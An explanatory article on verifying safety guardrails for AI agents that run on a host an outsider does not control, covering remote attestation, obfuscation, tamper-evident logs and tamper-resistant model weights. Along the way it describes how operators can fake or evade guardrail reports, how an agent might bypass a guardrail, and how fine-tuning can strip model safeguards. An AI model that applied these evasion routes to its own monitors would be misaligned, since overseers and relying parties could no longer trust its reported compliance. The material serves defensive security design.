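# Can Safety Checks That Run on an Untrusted Host Be Trusted by Anyone Else?

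## What must a safety check on someone else's machine prove?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by calling other programs, sending messages, filling in forms and sometimes spending money. Many developers add a guardrail, a program that inspects the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. Both run on a machine called the host. Whoever controls the host, whether its owner, an administrator or a cloud provider, is the operator. If only the operator cares how the agent behaves, running the guardrail on the same machine raises no special question of trust.

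The question comes up when an outsider has to act on the guardrail's report. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call this outsider the relying party in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force overview of how one computer can convince another of its state. They distinguish trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. The outsider can always choose to believe the report, but may have no good reason to when the operator controls the machine that produces it and may be lying.

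Suppose the owner of a small print shop runs a purchasing agent on the office computer. A paper seller lets the agent order at trade prices if it stays within a budget of $1,000 a month and does not pass the seller's price list to anyone else. A monitor on the same computer checks the agent's steps against both rules. With each order, it sends the seller's system a short report that the agent followed them. The owner is the operator, the monitor is the guardrail and the seller is the relying party. The owner has a reason to cheat, since the price list would be useful in bargaining with the seller's rivals.

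Sellers already have to decide whether to deal with such agents. Some retail sites accept them, while others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Shoppers are also wary. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

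Part of the problem goes away if the seller does the checking. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an open protocol, now managed by the FIDO Alliance industry group, for instructions such as buying two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The user signs a "mandate" that lists the constraints. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant then uses ordinary deterministic code to verify that the order meets every constraint, and the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The seller can therefore enforce a price cap on a single order even if the host is dishonest. But the paper seller sees only its own orders, so it cannot add up what the agent spent elsewhere that month. The mandate also doesn't show whether the price list left the office computer, and the seller's only evidence about that is the monitor's report.

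### Five claims in one report

A report that the check passed looks like one statement. It contains at least five, and a dishonest owner can attack each separately:

1. The host loaded the right check.
2. The check ran unaltered.
3. Everything the agent did passed through the check.
4. The report carries the check's real verdict, and the verdict is current.
5. When the check refused an action, the action did not happen.

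The easiest way to lie about a safety check is to run a different program. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the threat that a developer advertises a public guardrail, then answers users without it or with a modified copy. The effect is the same whether the developer is careless or malicious. Settings matter as much as code, because a monitor with its budget field set to $100,000 may match the genuine program byte for byte and still be useless to the seller.

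Loading the right program with the right settings doesn't guarantee that it stays unchanged while it runs. The owner could start the genuine monitor and then change it in memory so that it approves everything. The agent can do the same. Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in the program around the guardrail might let the agent bypass the guardrail by running its own commands alongside it.

Coverage is probably the hardest thing to establish, because the owner can deceive the seller without tampering with the check. The owner can run a second agent that isn't connected to the monitor, or copy the price list by hand, and the monitor's report will still be accurate about everything it received. The owner can also feed the monitor invented activity. Whether the owner hides activity or invents it, the seller lacks source integrity, the assurance that the data the check received matches the agent's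 actual inputs and actions.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that reading the owner's own records carefully cannot fix this. Suppose that in one month every action obeyed the rules and the log shows it. A second month was identical, except that the agent also sent out the price list and the owner left this out of the log. The two logs are the same, so any method that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Complied" would be false for the second month, so a method that never errs can never return it. However, a single authentic record of a violation is enough to refute a claim of compliance. Zhao's model allows the audited party to omit actions but not to invent them. The seller is no better off if the owner can do both.

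A record that the owner does not write would help. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's signed log passes verification but lists three emails, while the mail gateway's log lists four. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt for it. This works only for services that take part, and a rival wholesaler that has just received a confidential price list has little reason to sign a receipt.

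Someone between the monitor and the seller can attack the report itself by changing "refused" to "passed" or by resending an old favourable report. The owner can also withhold a bad report, so Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party deny access by default until it receives a valid report.

Some monitors only watch, so an order can go through even when the monitor correctly returns "refused". Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish enforcement before an action, which stops a forbidden call from executing, from an audit afterwards. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) calls for the stricter arrangement, in which the model proposes an action, a control environment outside the model authorizes and executes it, and the agent must not bypass a denial through another tool or agent. These controls restrain the agent, but an operator who has the card number can still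 place the refused order by hand. A refusal binds the operator only if the action needs something the operator cannot supply, such as the seller's acceptance of the order.

### How much of the machine the operator controls

How hard it is to tell these lies depends on the operator's power over the host, which can be graded in four levels, from weakest to strongest.

| Control of | What the operator can do |
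|---|---|
| The network | Read, delay, drop, replay or replace messages between the monitor and the seller |
| Ordinary software | Choose which programs run and with which settings; start a second agent |
| The operating system and hypervisor | Read and change the memory of ordinary programs; supply them with false files, false traffic and a false clock |
| The physical hardware | Open the case, attach devices to the chips, measure or disturb the power supply |

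A hypervisor is the software layer that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. The print shop's owner has all four kinds of control. A company that rents a virtual machine typically controls the software inside it, while the cloud provider controls the hypervisor and the hardware, so "the operator" may be two parties with different motives. Someone working remotely can also reach everything down to the hypervisor, but physical attacks require someone in the room.

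Birkholz and colleagues grade defences in a similar way. With minimal protection, the operating system separates programs from one another and restricts administrator rights. This does very little against the owner, who is the administrator. Moderate protection might be a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. High protection adds specialized hardware against people who open chips, disturb their power supply or measure their power use. They note that a device may deserve trust on one's own premises but not in someone else's hands. The seller is always in the worse position because its reports come from a computer on someone else's premises.

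### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Nearly every defence uses the same few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change gives a different one, and designers choose the function so that finding two files with the same hash is computationally infeasible. If the monitor's code is public, the seller can hash the right program, including its settings, and compare the result with the hash the host reports. Engineers call such a hash of loaded code and configuration a measurement. But the genuine monitor's hash is also public, so the host's owner can report it while running something else.

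Hashes can also protect a log. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks every link that follows. This catches tampering if an outsider holds a recent link; otherwise the owner can rebuild the whole chain. It does not catch an entry that was false when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on the "harness", the code that drives an agent and records its run. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

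None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A separate ledger outside the harness exposed all 28 cases, but their main tests assume an honest operator. To catch an operator who also rewrites the ledger, they needed a copy held by someone else. They used the model provider's stored versions of 708 calls, which matched the ledger byte for byte. A print shop that ran its model on the office computer would have no provider to hold such a copy.

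The signer makes a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signature gives the seller only limited evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with each other across organisations, notes that a signed record proves only that the signer committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. That commitment is still useful in a dispute. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of the "agent card", a file now in use in which an operator lists an agent's name and skills. A signature ties the card to its publisher, but the operator writes the contents, and a malicious operator can put anything in it.

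If the monitor's private key is on the office computer, the owner can copy it from disk or memory, or leave it there and give the signing program a false report. Either way the signature is valid, because it shows only that someone with access to the key signed, and the owner has access. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, signature verification detected every change they made: one random byte of a signed document in 100 trials, the agent's response in another 100, and a line of the guardrail's code in ten. But the signing key belonged to Amazon's cloud platform, and the developer, who played the cheat, could not reach it. A developer with that key could have signed a false document that passed verification.

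So the seller needs to know whose key it is looking at and where that key is kept. A certificate is a signed statement about a public key, such as that it belongs to a certain company. Another certificate may vouch for the key that signed the first, and so on up to a key that the relying party already holds and accepts, called its trust anchor. Birkholz and colleagues make the relying party responsible for checking the whole path, including whether an issuer has since revoked a certificate. A certificate in the owner's name identifies the owner, while one from a processor manufacturer can state that the private key exists only inside a particular chip. If that is true, the owner cannot simply sign at will, and the seller has to trust the manufacturer and its hardware instead of the owner.

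A report with a valid signature may still be old. The usual remedy is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the seller sends and the signer must include in the signed report. If the report contains that number, it was signed after the seller's request. A timestamp would be simpler, but many TEEs have no internal clock, and the operator may control the external one. A nonce also establishes freshness only approximately. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in a report may be much older than its signature, and that the machine's state may change just after signing. A monitor could judge the agent's activity at nine, sign the report at noon with the seller's new nonce, and pass the seller's test, even though the report doesn't cover the three hours in between.

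### Why integrity rests on a secret

Integrity here means that nobody altered the check or its data, and confidentiality means that nobody read what should stay secret. The paper seller cares mainly about integrity. The seller seems to lose little if the owner can read the monitor's memory but not write to it, since most of the data there concerns the owner's own purchases and reading it doesn't change any verdict.

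The exception is the attestation key, the secret key with which the hardware signs its statement of what code it loaded. An owner who copies this key can sign a false report that the genuine monitor was loaded on a machine where it never ran. The owner doesn't need to alter the monitor to do this. Birkholz and colleagues call confidentiality of the signing key "vital" for this reason. A flaw that only lets the operator read data can therefore destroy integrity. One such flaw is a side channel, which leaks information through timing, memory access, power use or other physical effects of a computation.

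The secret key needs protection before the owner buys the machine. Some manufacturers generate keys outside the device and copy them in, so each key must exist unencrypted at some point, whether inside a secure chip or only behind a factory's locked doors. Anyone who copies the key there can forge reports, just as an owner who extracts it later could.

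## Can software alone protect a check from the machine's owner?

The cheapest protection for the paper seller would be a program it could send by email. If the monitor carried its own signing key in a form that the shop's owner could neither read nor misuse, the shop would need no special processor and the seller wouldn't have to trust a manufacturer. Cryptographers have worked on versions of this idea since the 1990s, but none of their constructions can yet protect a key this way on an office computer.

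### Programs on strangers' computers

In the 1990s many researchers expected people to use "mobile agents", programs that would travel from one computer to another to do tasks for them. An agent looking for a cheap flight might visit several airlines' servers and buy a ticket at the last one. Each airline would control the machine the agent was running on, so a dishonest airline could read the customer's maximum price, erase a rival's offer, or copy the key that signed purchases. Researchers called this the malicious host problem, and the paper seller faces it too. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle surveyed ways to secure electronic transactions with such agents and thought this was the hardest of the agents' security problems.

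The problem looked hopeless because a computer has to read a program's instructions to follow them. In 1998 Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed encrypting the function a program computes and letting the host run it in encrypted form. Suppose Alice's function is 3x² + 5x + 2 and Bob has the input, x = 4. Alice encrypts the numbers 3, 5 and 2 with a scheme that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without decrypting anything. Bob multiplies the encrypted 3 by 16 and the encrypted 5 by 4, adds both to the encrypted 2, and sends back an encrypted 70. Only Alice can decrypt these numbers, so Bob learns neither her function's three numbers nor the answer.

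Their method covered polynomials like this one. Others extended it to Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates. In 2009 Craig Gentry constructed fully homomorphic encryption, which can evaluate any such circuit on encrypted data. But the answer still comes out encrypted. According to *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, computing with encrypted functions works only if the sender of the code alone learns the result. If the host is to receive any output, somebody has to trust a third party at least minimally. This applies to a guardrail that blocks actions, because the office computer has to know whether to go ahead.

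A monitor that only reports could send the seller an encrypted verdict. However, the shop's owner would choose the monitor's input, just as Bob chose x. Bob could also have sent Alice the result of a different calculation. Encryption hides the function, but Bob would need a separate cryptographic proof to show that he evaluated it correctly.

### What Barak and colleagues proved about obfuscation

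Obfuscation would remove the restriction on who learns the answer. An obfuscated program takes ordinary inputs and gives ordinary outputs, but nobody can understand its code. The seller could put a signing key inside the monitor, obfuscate the whole program and let the owner run it. The monitor would sign a report only when the check passed, and the owner could not extract the key to sign anything else.

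Programmers have scrambled code for decades, often to stop people from modifying games. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) compares this to the Caesar cipher because people regularly break such scrambling. A scheme with a mathematical proof of security would be much more useful. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (first presented in 2001), defines what such a proof would have to establish and shows that no general method can meet that standard.

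They define an obfuscator O for circuits by three conditions. The obfuscated circuit O(C) must compute the same function as the original circuit C. It may be larger, but only by a polynomial factor. It must also be a "virtual black box": whatever anyone can efficiently compute from the code of O(C), they could also compute if they could only submit inputs to C and see the outputs. Formally, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S and a negligible function ε such that, for every circuit C,

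|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|)

The attacker A receives the obfuscated code, while the simulator S receives only the size of C and query access to C. "Negligible" means that ε shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the circuit grows. Both algorithms output a single bit, so the definition protects only against an attacker trying to answer one yes-or-no question about the program. Barak and colleagues chose this weak requirement because ruling it out makes an impossibility proof stronger.

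They proved that if one-way functions exist, no obfuscator meets this definition for all circuits. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. For obfuscators that run efficiently, the result holds without that assumption, because an efficient obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function.

The counterexample uses two programs and two long random strings, α and β. The first program, C, outputs β if its input is α and zeros otherwise. The second, D, takes a program as input and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only query the two programs would have to guess α to get anything but zeros from C. The chance of guessing it falls exponentially with the length of the strings, so to this person C looks the same as a program that always outputs zeros. Someone who has the code can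 run D on C and get a 1, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled both. If the all-zeros program replaced C, the result would almost certainly be 0, so the code reveals a bit of information that queries do not.

To turn this into a statement about one program, Barak and colleagues combine C and D and add an input that selects which one runs. Circuits need one more step, because a circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length and the obfuscated C may be too long to feed into D. Barak and colleagues therefore redesign D so that it outputs encrypted bits of α and performs logic operations on encrypted bits. The attacker can then use D to evaluate C gate by gate on the encrypted α, and D outputs α if the final result decrypts to β.

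The proof shows only that some programs cannot be obfuscated, so obfuscation might still protect a particular monitor's secrets. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and point to earlier constructions that obfuscate point functions, which give a positive answer on exactly one input, as a password check does. A function that anyone can reconstruct from a few queries is also trivially safe to obfuscate, because its code reveals nothing more than those queries do.

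Another of their results is more worrying for the seller. They construct signature schemes that meet the standard definition of security, but whose secret key anyone can compute from any program that signs with it. No obfuscation could hide such a key inside a monitor. These schemes are contrived too, but they mean that the seller cannot run an arbitrary secure signature scheme through a general-purpose obfuscator and expect the key to stay hidden, even if the obfuscator is allowed unlimited computing time and occasional errors in its output. The seller therefore needs a proof about the specific program.

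### Obfuscation after 2001

Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, that their theorem does not rule out. It guarantees only that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one a given obfuscated version came from. This doesn't necessarily hide any particular secret, because if every program that does the monitor's job reveals the key, the obfuscated one will too. But cryptographers have learned to design programs for which this guarantee is enough to protect a key inside.

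For years nobody knew whether such an obfuscator could exist. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build one for all polynomial-size circuits if four hardness assumptions hold, as cryptographers believe they do. One concerns bilinear maps, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography. Two concern linear equations that contain errors. In learning with errors (LWE), every equation has a small error, while in learning parity with noise, only a few equations have errors. The fourth assumption is that a very simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists.

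A large quantum computer would break the construction. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) notes that quantum attacks break the assumption on bilinear maps, and that no version from well-founded assumptions is known to resist them. Lattice problems, which include LWE, are the natural replacement, but Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that all current lattice-based candidates use new, non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. The hardness of established lattice problems is also less certain than it was. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that undermines two structured relatives of LWE, though apparently not generic LWE.

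Speed is the more immediate obstacle. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin (2026) writes that the schemes with the best security proofs have a run time of more than the tenth power of a security setting, usually set to 100 or 120, and that a real program would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer design called Diamond iO is far faster, but it relies on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project to make obfuscation practical, lists the project as 10% complete.

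A third line of work, "local mixing", adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for others with the same function. It does not try to reduce security to a known hard problem. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls this a "wild and risky bet", given how many earlier attempts to hide keys inside readable software have failed. Today's hash functions became dependable through decades of attack and repair, and the designers of local mixing hope to use AI to compress that process into a few years.

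Even if one of these efforts succeeds and obfuscation needs little computation, the paper seller would still have trouble with its budget rule, because the owner can copy an obfuscated program. Say the owner saves a copy of the monitor on the first of the month, when its running total is zero. After a $900 order, the owner goes back to the saved copy, which approves another $900 order and signs a genuine report. A rule that applies to each order separately, such as a maximum price, would still work, but a monthly limit needs a memory that the owner cannot reset. Buterin proposes keeping such records on a blockchain.

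### Timing the answer

Software-based attestation needs no secret in the device. The verifier asks the device a question about its own memory and times the answer. SWATT (2004) applied this method to small embedded devices, and Pioneer (2005) applied it to ordinary computers.

The verifier sends a nonce, which determines the order in which the device must read its memory while computing a checksum, so the device cannot prepare the answer in advance. If someone has altered the program, the device can still produce the right checksum by keeping a clean copy of the original elsewhere and redirecting each read to it. Redirection takes extra instructions, and the checksum involves enough reads for the verifier to measure the total delay. A correct answer that arrives on time is therefore evidence that the memory is clean. Pioneer uses this method to establish that a small verification program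 is intact. That program then hashes the software of interest and starts it.

The argument depends on four assumptions about the device and its surroundings:

- The verifier knows the exact hardware, since a faster processor could make up for the delay.
- Nobody can write a faster version of the checksum code, which is difficult to prove.
- The device gets no outside help while it answers.
- The connection is direct, so that network delays do not drown out the difference.

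These assumptions are plausible for a sensor on a workbench. They don't hold for the print shop, whose owner can buy a faster processor or have a second computer with a clean copy of the monitor compute the answer. The seller also has to time the response over the internet, where varying delays make the measurement less precise.

Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) attacked the method on the kind of small devices it was designed for. They assumed an attacker who already controls the device's software, and tried to break the guarantee that no malicious program can remain on a device that passes the test. One of their two generic attacks builds malicious behaviour out of fragments of the legitimate code. The other compresses the legitimate code to make room for malicious code. They also designed specific attacks on SWATT and on schemes based on ICE, a related technique, and ran all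 the attacks on commodity sensors. They thought these schemes would be difficult to fix.

Two of SWATT's designers, Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, published a refutation in 2010, and Castelluccia's group replied to it. Specialists disagreed over whether the attacks worked, which is itself a reason for outsiders to be cautious. The security of software-based attestation depends on instruction timings and memory layout, which differ between devices. In *Practical Analysis Framework for Software-based Attestation Scheme*, Li, Hu and colleagues describe the design of such protocols as error-prone.

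Research has continued where the assumptions are easiest to defend. In a dissertation on embedded devices, Surminski presents RealSWATT, the first software-based scheme for devices that must meet strict real-time deadlines. Other designers have added a little hardware, such as read-only memory for the checking code and protected storage for a key, which is a step towards hardware attestation.

### Logs that survive a break-in

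Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), accepted that an attacker might capture the machine and pursued the more limited goal of protecting what it had recorded before then. Their method requires little computation and works on ordinary computers.

The machine starts with a secret key that a trusted party also holds. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first log entry, then puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key, and deletes the old one. It repeats this for every entry. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot work backwards to any earlier key. If the attacker changes entry 300, its authentication code no longer matches, and the trusted party can detect this by recomputing the keys from the first one. Cryptographers call a scheme forward-secure if a stolen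 key does not endanger what came before the theft. Jason Holt later extended the idea to digital signatures, which let an auditor check the log without holding a secret that would also allow forgery.

The protection ends at the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey concede in their patent on the method that nobody can trust the entries written after that. Kelsey repeated the point in a message that Travis H. (2006) quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote*, saying that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

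Forward-secure logs therefore protect well against intruders but poorly against the machine's owner. If an intruder takes over the print shop's computer in June, the seller can still rely on the entries from May. But the owner had control before the first entry. An owner who copied the starting key then can compute every later key and rewrite the log at any time. The owner can also have the monitor record false entries from the start.

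As with a hash chain, the seller can stop the owner from rewriting entries later if the monitor sends the seller each entry's hash immediately. An owner who wants to hide something then has to do it right away, before knowing which entries the seller will ask about or what other evidence will turn up.

### Safeguards inside the model's weights

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and an agent whose model refused to break the rules might not need a monitor. If the shop uses an open-weight model, however, the owner has a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can change them. Owners usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples.

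Earlier studies cited in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody is trying to remove them. To prevent this, *Deep Ignorance* filtered information related to biological threats out of the training data, so that the model never learned it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They outperformed the alternatives against every attack but one, and harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge. This is the most durable result of its kind so far, but it measures how much effort an attacker needs, and an owner who holds the weights can keep fine-tuning until the money runs out.

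Such results are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Until tests like these are routine, the seller can infer little from a developer's statement that a model is "tamper-resistant".

Filtering wouldn't protect the price list in any case, because it works by keeping knowledge out of the model, and the shop's agent needs the seller's prices to place an order. The agent would keep the prices private only if it had been trained to, and the owner could train that away or run a different model.

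## How does remote attestation work?

A manufacturer can design a processor to use its built-in signing key only for statements about what code it has loaded. The print shop's owner still decides what runs on the computer. But if the design holds, the owner cannot run other code in place of the genuine monitor and still get a signed statement that the monitor is running.

This procedure is called remote attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe it as a set of roles, and one company may fill several of them. The host is the attester, and its signed attestation report is the evidence. A verifier checks the evidence against a policy and gives the relying party a result, which may be a plain yes or no. The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch that the chip protects its key and measures code correctly. It also relies on a reference value provider to supply the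 measurements of good software. If the paper seller wrote the monitor, it can provide that program's reference value itself and also act as its own verifier.

### One attestation, step by step

1. The host loads the monitor into a TEE. Before the code runs, the hardware hashes it and keeps the measurement where the code cannot change it.
2. The seller sends a nonce.
3. The monitor passes the nonce to the hardware, along with any other data that the report should cover.
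4. The hardware puts the measurement, its firmware version, its debug setting and the monitor's data into an attestation report, and signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the report and sends the seller the result.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the last step to three checks. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match a value the verifier trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. In practice, the verifier should also check the debug setting, because a TEE in debug mode can let the operator inspect its memory.

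Verifiers also check the firmware version. In February 2024 AMD disclosed two flaws in SEV-SNP, its TEE for virtual machines. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, the flaws allowed privileged attackers to read stale data from a virtual machine or damage its integrity. Google fixed its own servers, but a host elsewhere with the old firmware could still produce a correctly signed report with the right measurement. Verifiers therefore set a minimum version. AMD derives the attestation key partly from the version number, so old firmware cannot sign as if it were new.

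### A toy measurement chain

The monitor runs on a kernel, the core of the operating system, and a bootloader starts the kernel. Either could tamper with the monitor, so the seller needs to know about them too. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which read-only code built into the machine hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then hashes the kernel. The kernel can do the same for an application such as the monitor, so each program's hash is recorded before that program can tamper with anything.

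Many systems keep this record in a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next file)

A toy rule can stand in for the hash. It multiplies the register's old value by 37, adds the file's number, divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 0. Suppose the owner changes one line of the monitor so that it no longer looks for the price list in outgoing messages, which changes the file's number from 342 to 796.

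| File loaded | File's number | Register with the genuine monitor | Register with the altered monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Kernel | 587 | 433 | 433 |
| Monitor | 342 (altered: 796) | 219 | 673 |
| Settings | 105 | 136 | 790 |

For the genuine monitor, 433 × 37 + 342 is 16,363, which leaves a remainder of 219. The settings file is the same in both cases, but the final values differ because each depends on everything before it. The seller expects 136, sees 790 and rejects the report.

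The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a settings file with the number 460 would bring the altered machine's register back to 136. A real hash function such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, rules this out in practice. But a harmless bug fix changes the final value just as sabotage does, so the seller needs a new reference value for every release.

### Tying the report to one answer

The measurement identifies the program but not its output. In Jin and colleagues' system, the measured program also computes d = Hash(input, output) and includes d in the data that the hardware signs.

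Suppose an order is numbered 268, the verdict "refused" is numbered 730 and "passed" is numbered 511. The monitor refuses the order. Under the toy rule, 268 × 37 + 730 is 10,646, so d is 556. The owner changes the verdict to "passed" and sends it on with the genuine report. The seller recomputes d from the message it received, gets 337 instead of 556, and knows that someone changed the order or the verdict.

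The hardware signs whatever data the program supplies, so the seller couldn't trust d on its own. The owner could write a program that supplies the hash of an order and a made-up verdict. The seller can believe d only because the measurement identifies a program whose public code shows that it hashes its real input and output. Even then, the input may not match what the agent did.

Bicakci proposes a similar record for public grants. It would link the applicant's original file, the cleaned-up text the model read, the model and scoring rubric, and the resulting evaluation. An appeal board could then check whether the agency used the rubric it declared, but not whether the score was fair.

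The signed data can also include a public key. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service for running language models in which each virtual machine creates a key pair inside its TEE and puts the public key in its report. The customer encrypts requests to that key, so the machines that pass the messages along cannot read them. If nothing tied the report to the machine receiving the requests, an operator could try a relay attack, presenting a genuine machine's report as its own.

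Ordinary network equipment can break this link. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner et al., 2026), a draft led by the US research organisation MITRE, gives the example of a load balancer that decrypts incoming traffic and encrypts it again, so the customer sees the load balancer's key instead of the TEE's. Spina, Warner and colleagues expect this to affect most real deployments. They suggest either using equipment that forwards traffic without decrypting it or adding a second layer of encryption inside the first.

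### Who checks the report

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to verify a host's evidence. In the background-check model, the host sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. In the passport model, the host sends the evidence directly to the verifier and gets a signed result that it can show to many relying parties.

Cohere uses both. For hosts with AMD processors, a proxy program on the customer's own machine sends the nonce and checks the processor's report. For hosts with Intel processors, an online service called Intel Trust Authority checks the report and issues a token valid for a few minutes. A customer who doubts the service can ask Intel for attestation reports showing that the service ran unmodified code in Intel enclaves, but still has to trust Intel's hardware. Cohere says customers need not take its word for what code is running, but the proxy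 is also Cohere's program, so a customer who wants to be independent of Cohere has to check the proxy as well.

Spina and colleagues want hosts to disclose which parties stand between the chip and the relying party. There may be only the manufacturer's certificates, or the cloud provider or manufacturer may run a service that checks the hardware's report and issues its own token. The draft does not rank these arrangements, because customers face different threats. But a token from the cloud provider's own service is worth very little to a relying party that suspects the provider.

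### What each kind of hardware protects

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single program in an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component found in most office computers. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, also have a confidential mode.

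| Technology | What it isolates | What it measures | Does it encrypt memory? | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program | The enclave's initial code and data | Yes | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The machine's initial memory; later boot stages in four extendable registers | Yes | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The machine's initial memory; later boot stages often through a virtual TPM | Yes | AMD, and the supplier of any virtual TPM |
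| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a customer's larger one | The enclave's image, including its kernel and application | Only on some processors; the isolation does not depend on it | Amazon, including its hypervisor |
| TPM | Its own keys and registers | Whatever the boot software feeds it | No | The TPM's maker, the firmware and the operating system |
| Nvidia confidential GPU | Work and data on the GPU | GPU firmware, driver and security settings | Encrypts data on the way to the GPU; the H100 model does not encrypt its own memory | Nvidia |

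An enclave leaves the operating system outside the protected area, so the seller has less code to worry about, but developers usually have to adapt their programs to run in it. A confidential virtual machine runs ordinary software but includes a whole kernel in the protected area. The virtual machine's initial measurement often covers little more than the virtual firmware that starts it. A verifier that checked only this value and ignored the later registers could accept any kernel and any monitor.

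Memory encryption protects against people who read the memory chips directly. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Nitro's isolation, however, comes mainly from the hypervisor, so Jin and colleagues list Amazon's hypervisor among the things they trust, both to measure code correctly and to protect the keys. That trust is reasonable if the suspect is a developer who rents the machine, but the scheme offers no protection against Amazon.

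A TPM gives the seller the least assurance. Birkholz and colleagues note that it doesn't actively collect measurements, so another component has to supply them. It also doesn't stop an administrator from changing the monitor in memory after start-up. The print shop probably has only a TPM, because Intel has left SGX out of its desktop and laptop processors since about 2021, and TDX and SEV-SNP are features of server processors. To use either, the shop would have to rent a confidential virtual machine in the cloud. The seller might prefer that, since the owner would no longer have physical access to the hardware.

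Attesting a model that runs on a GPU requires reports from both the GPU and the processor, which have separate keys and manufacturers. Spina and colleagues require both reports to use nonces derived from the same inputs, so that an operator can't reuse one device's report in another session. If a server has eight GPUs, each must produce a report, and the whole server fails attestation if any one GPU does. Spina and colleagues also say a GPU report should confirm memory encryption. However, the H100 encrypts traffic between the processor and GPU, and relies on access controls and the chip's packaging to protect the GPU's own memory.

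The same draft describes hardware attestation keys as "not extractable". Manufacturers aim for this, but researchers have extracted such keys from some chips. The draft also excludes physical attacks and leaves them to the cloud provider's security staff. This does not help a relying party who suspects the provider.

### How the verifier learns which hash is good

Even if the seller wrote the monitor, it still needs reference values for the kernel and the virtual firmware, which others wrote. Some of these values come from the cloud provider. SecurityWeek reported that Google, for example, signs the launch measurements of the firmware in its SEV-SNP and TDX virtual machines. Since a verifier may need values from many suppliers, a working group is drafting a common format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which appears in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

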